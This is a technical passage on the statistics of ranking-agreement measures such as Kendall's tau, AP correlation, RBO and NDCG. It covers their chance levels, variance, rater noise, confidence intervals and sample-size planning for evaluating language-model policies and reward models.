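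NDCG's chance level depends on the quality scores. If the responses have qualities of 10, 9, 5, 2 and 1, random ordering gives every position an average quality of 5.4, and NDCG averages 0.82. The next table subtracts each measure's chance level and divides by one minus that level, so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1.

| Measure | Random order | Policy 1 (top swap) | Policy 1, rescaled | Policy 2 (bottom swap), rescaled |
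|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AP correlation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| NDCG | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.20 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |

An RBO of 0.90 looks better than a tau of 0.80, but it is less than halfway from chance to perfect.

Some weighted correlations average less than zero over random rankings. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, examines versions that weight each item by its positions in both rankings. When an item's weight is the sum of contributions from its two positions, each ranking's top item gets a large weight. If the top items differ, the two rankings put them in opposite orders, so random rankings tend to score below zero. With five items, Lombardo's weighted tau averages −0.07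 if the contribution of position $i$ falls as $1/i$ and −0.25 if it falls as $1/i^2$.

The effect grows with length. Lombardo compared a random ranking of films with a ranking by viewers' ratings. Tau was 0.02, but weighted tau was −0.28 with contributions of $1/i$ and −0.53 with $1/(i+1)^2$, which a reader could mistake for strong disagreement. The proposed correction is an increasing function that leaves −1 and 1 unchanged and brings the random average to zero. It changed the two weighted tau values to 0.00 and 0.02. The correction never changes which of two policies scores higher on a single prompt, but because it is nonlinear, it can change which has the higher average over many prompts.

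### How far luck moves a score

Yilmaz and colleagues noted that tau's distribution under random ordering is known, so researchers can test whether a correlation could be due to chance. They left the distribution of AP correlation to later work. The variance of AP correlation under random ordering is easy to derive, and the same derivation works for tau.

In a randomly ordered list, $C(i)$ is the number of items above position $i$ that belong above the item there. That item is equally likely to be the best so far, the second best, and so on, so $C(i)$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $i-1$ and has variance $(i^2-1)/12$. The counts at different positions are independent, because the order of the earlier items doesn't affect where the next one ranks among them.

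Tau is twice the sum of these counts divided by the number of pairs, minus one. Adding up the variances gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tau) = \frac{16}{n^2(n-1)^2}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{i^2-1}{12} = \frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

AP correlation divides each count by $i-1$ before averaging, so each term's variance becomes $(i^2-1)/(12(i-1)^2)$, which simplifies to $(i+1)/(12(i-1))$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tau_{AP}) = \frac{4}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{i+1}{12(i-1)}$$

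| Candidates | Variance of tau | Variance of AP correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.170 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.0095 | 0.0080 |

Top weighting doesn't always add noise. With eight or more candidates, AP correlation varies less than tau under random ordering, and in very long lists its variance is about three quarters of tau's. Both coefficients average the fractions $C(i)/(i-1)$ over positions, but AP correlation weights the positions equally, while tau gives more weight to lower ones. In a long list, most of the fractions have similar variances, and they are independent, so weighting them equally gives nearly the lowest variance. The fraction at the second position varies the most because it can only be 0 or 1, and it raises AP correlation's variance more in a short list, where it is a larger share of the average.

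With five candidates, either coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.41 on one prompt, so we can learn almost nothing from a single prompt. Averaging over the 369 test prompts that Haldar and colleagues used reduces the standard deviation to 0.021. Their untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model had a pairwise accuracy of 48.6%, or a tau of −0.03, which could easily be due to chance. After training, its tau was 0.13, about six standard deviations above zero.

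### Wrong labels at the top

The comparison changes when the policy ranking and the reference ranking nearly agree. Suppose a policy correctly ranks five responses from A to E, but a rater wrongly prefers B to A. AP correlation falls from 1 to 0.5, and tau falls from 1 to 0.8. If the rater had instead wrongly preferred E to D, AP correlation would fall only to 0.875, while tau would still fall to 0.8.

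If raters get the top pair wrong 30% of the time, the perfect policy's AP correlation averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and its tau averages 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The noise is 2.5 times as large for AP correlation, but so is the penalty when a policy misorders A and B, so the two measures are equally good at detecting a difference in how policies order the top pair. AP correlation is worse at detecting differences elsewhere. If two policies differ only in how they order D and E, their AP correlations differ by 0.125, about half the standard deviation caused by rater errors on the top pair. Their tau values differ by 0.2, about twice the corresponding standard deviation.

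With few topics, Ferro found narrower confidence intervals for tau than for AP correlation, even though the null variance is lower for AP correlation in long lists. This may be because the rankings in that study mostly agreed, and their disagreements were concentrated among the best systems.

How much this matters depends on whether the best responses are the hardest to order. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most relevant evidence. Experts ranked reports that six AI research tools wrote to answer computer science questions, comparing three reports at a time, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each comparison, and a judge model scored the same reports.

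| Tools compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement of judge model with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two best | 55% | 43% |
| Three best | 57% | 45% |
| All six | 55% | 52% |
| Best, a middling one and worst | 64% | 71% |
| Best and worst | 73% | 84% |

The judge model matched the experts about half as often when comparing reports from the two best tools as when comparing reports from the best and the worst. This shows that close contests are hard, since the two best tools were close in quality. Hwang and colleagues don't report agreement on the two worst tools, so we can't conclude that good answers are harder to compare than bad ones with the same gap in quality. Much of the disagreement was also about whether the reports differed in quality at all. Giving half credit when one expert declared a tie and the other didn't raised overall agreement between experts from 55% to 83%.

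People also sometimes change their minds about close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days. They preferred the same response again 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. This 15-point gap is in the expected direction but could be chance, given so few comparisons. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" pairs.

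In a candidate set like that of Haldar and colleagues, the close pairs are mostly near the top. A team that wants to use AP correlation there can spend more of its rating budget on the top responses. If a single rater gets the top pair wrong 30% of the time, a majority of three independent raters gets it wrong 22% of the time, and a majority of five gets it wrong 16% of the time. Extra ratings of an obviously terrible response would reduce error much less for the same money.

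### How well each coefficient separates systems

Two retrieval studies suggest that top weighting does not consistently make differences easier to detect. Ferro found top-weighted AP correlation and unweighted tau about equally good at distinguishing pairs of quality measures. Kutlu and colleagues re-ran several earlier comparisons of low-cost evaluation methods under eight coefficients, and neither tau nor AP correlation was consistently better at separating the methods.

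In one experiment, they compared methods that rank search systems without any relevance judgments. These are the correlations with the true rankings:

| Method | Fifth TREC, tau | Fifth TREC, AP correlation | Tenth TREC, tau | Tenth TREC, AP correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.419 | 0.281 | 0.609 | 0.357 |
| Score | 0.474 | 0.343 | 0.571 | 0.341 |
| Score.EM | 0.475 | 0.345 | 0.571 | 0.340 |
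| Vote.EM | 0.482 | 0.334 | 0.582 | 0.351 |

In the fifth TREC, the best and worst methods differed by 0.06 under both tau and AP correlation. In the tenth, they differed by 0.04 under tau and 0.02 under AP correlation. The two coefficients had different winners in the fifth TREC, where the leading methods were very close. In the tenth, random sampling ranked first under both but last under Gao and Oard's $\tau_{GAP}$, which also weights pairs by the difference in quality.

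A second experiment compared methods of choosing which documents to judge. With 100 judgments per topic, Hedge had a slightly higher tau than MM-NS (0.935 to 0.928) but scored lower on the significance-aware coefficient that Kutlu and colleagues proposed (0.859 to 0.894). Cormack and Lynam's version, which counts only pairs with a significant true difference, gave every method at least 0.995 with as few as 50 judgments per topic. It removes so much noise that the methods' scores are almost identical. When one method was clearly better, as in a test of measures for incomplete judgments, all the coefficients agreed.

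Kutlu and colleagues also note that most earlier researchers never tested whether the difference between two correlations was significant. Many of these reversals may therefore be noise. A coefficient that separates methods more widely isn't better if it also varies more from sample to sample.

### Prompts are the unit

Five candidates give ten pairs, so 369 prompts give 3,690 pairs. They aren't 3,690 independent pieces of evidence, because putting one response in the wrong place can misorder several pairs at once. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, recommends analysing results item by item and quotes a standard formula for how much grouping inflates the variance. If each group has $k$ measurements with correlation $\rho$ between them, the factor is

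$$1 + \rho(k-1)$$

If the pairs in a candidate set were independent, the variance of tau under random ordering would be one divided by the number of pairs. The true variance is $(2n+5)/9$ times that, where $n$ is the number of candidates. This factor is 1.67 with five candidates and 5 with 20. It can be larger in real data, because a policy may order responses well on some prompts and badly on others.

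The safe procedure is to calculate one score per prompt and treat the prompts as the sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) models them as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions and recommends reporting a standard error with every average. When prompts are related, such as several questions about the same passage, the sampling unit is the group. On popular benchmarks, accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard error.

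A researcher can compute a bootstrap interval without a formula for the measure's variance. The researcher draws as many prompts as the test contains, with replacement, and keeps each prompt's whole candidate set together. To compare two policies, the researcher also keeps both policies' scores for each prompt together and records the difference between the policies' average scores. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

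*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against confidence intervals based on the normal distribution when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and gives a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions as an example. The bootstrap can also fail on tests this small. If a policy finds the best response on all 20 prompts, every resample has a top-1 accuracy of 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width. An exact binomial interval would extend down to 83%.

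When the question is whether a measure predicts win rate across policies, each policy supplies only one data point, however many prompts the test has. According to *GYROval*, methods that correct for grouping usually need about 50 groups, and with panels of 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Shang and colleagues compared 13 reward models and Malik and colleagues compared 17, so both studies are in this range. Hwang and colleagues had only six tools to rank, and the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and the experts' rose from 0.40 to 0.70 when they left one tool out. For random orders of six items, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.35, so 0.40 alone is weak evidence of agreement.

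### How many prompts, and how many candidates

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two policies at the usual 5% level, a test needs roughly

$$m = \frac{7.85\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the policies' scores on one prompt. Two policies usually find the same prompts hard, and this makes the difference less variable. If each policy's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and their scores have correlation $r$, then $\sigma_d^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r)$. With five candidates and the variance that tau has under random ordering, the requirements are:

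| Difference in tau | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 260 | 130 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 1,050 | 520 | 210 |
| 0.02 | 6,500 | 3,300 | 1,300 |

AP correlation needs about 2% more. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does similar calculations for accuracy scores and can simulate cases where two models tend to succeed on the same items. It also corrects for testing many pairs of models. Without a correction, 15 independent comparisons between equally good policies would produce at least one false positive 54% of the time.

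The disagreement between measures on Haldar and colleagues' 7B policies is hard to interpret because the test had only 369 prompts. The policies' highest and lowest top-1 accuracies differ by 2.1 percentage points. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 7,400 prompts if the policies' successes were unrelated, or about 1,500 if they had a correlation of 0.8.

A team can also rank more candidates per prompt. Going from five to ten lowers tau's variance under random ordering from 0.167 to 0.062, a factor of 2.7, while doubling the number of prompts halves the variance of the average. Both options double the number of responses to score, so adding candidates seems to reduce variance more for the same amount of scoring. Wen and colleagues' results for reward models mostly support this.

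But extra candidates reduce only the noise within each prompt. If a policy's true agreement varies between prompts with a standard deviation above about 0.21, doubling the prompts is better than doubling the candidates. Doubling the prompts is also better if people have to compare every pair, because going from five candidates to ten raises the number of comparisons per prompt from 10 to 45. Top-1 accuracy gains least from longer lists, since each prompt still gives only one yes-or-no result.

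### Uncertainty in RBO

Sampling more prompts doesn't remove uncertainty about the rankings themselves. Corsi and Urbano separate two sources of this uncertainty in RBO: items beyond the end of the observed lists, and tied items whose order is unknown. For each source, they calculate the lowest and highest possible scores and call the difference the *residual*.

The score is lowest if no unseen items match, and highest if they all match as early as possible. In one of the paper's examples, the first six items of two lists are visible and $p$ is 0.8. The extrapolated score is 0.70, with bounds of 0.62 and 0.75. If some of the visible items are tied, the bounds widen to 0.47 and 0.97.

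Trying every way of breaking the ties soon becomes impossible, so they built two algorithms. The first searches for the lowest score by placing a tied item as late as possible in one list and as early as possible in the other. The item then counts as shared only at a late depth, and the late places in the second list stay free for other tied items. The second algorithm searches for the highest score by going down the lists and picking the tied items that create matches soonest. They did not prove that the algorithms always find the extremes, but checked them by brute force on 100,000 artificial pairs of rankings.

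TREC rankings average almost 1,000 documents, so unseen items hardly matter. Ties changed the score by more than 0.1 in about 7% of comparisons at $p = 0.9$. In artificial pairs of lists with many ties and at most 25 items in the shorter list, the average residual at $p = 0.9$ was 0.06 from unseen items, 0.18 from ties and 0.24 from both together.

The treatment of ties can change a decision. Corsi and Urbano compared a search system with a faster version of itself and counted how many of 50 topics had an RBO of at least 0.99 between the two rankings. When they allowed for unseen items but averaged over ties, 44 topics passed. When they used the lowest score possible given both unseen items and ties, 37 passed. The faster version was equally good on 49 topics, so the stricter test would have wrongly flagged several topics.

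With a fixed candidate set, both lists are complete, so only ties can leave a residual. If A and B are tied in the reference, a policy that gets everything else right has a residual of 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. Corsi and Urbano warn that such bounds can make people too cautious, and suggest that a probabilistic version, like a confidence interval, would be better.

Suppose 400 prompts each have a tie between A and B, and a policy orders everything else correctly. At $p = 0.5$, its average RBO must lie between 0.50 and 1. If the policy is right about each tied pair with probability one half, independently, the average will almost certainly be between 0.72 and 0.78. That narrower range is wrong if the policy systematically favours the better or the worse of the tied responses, and checking whether it does requires finer judgments of those pairs.
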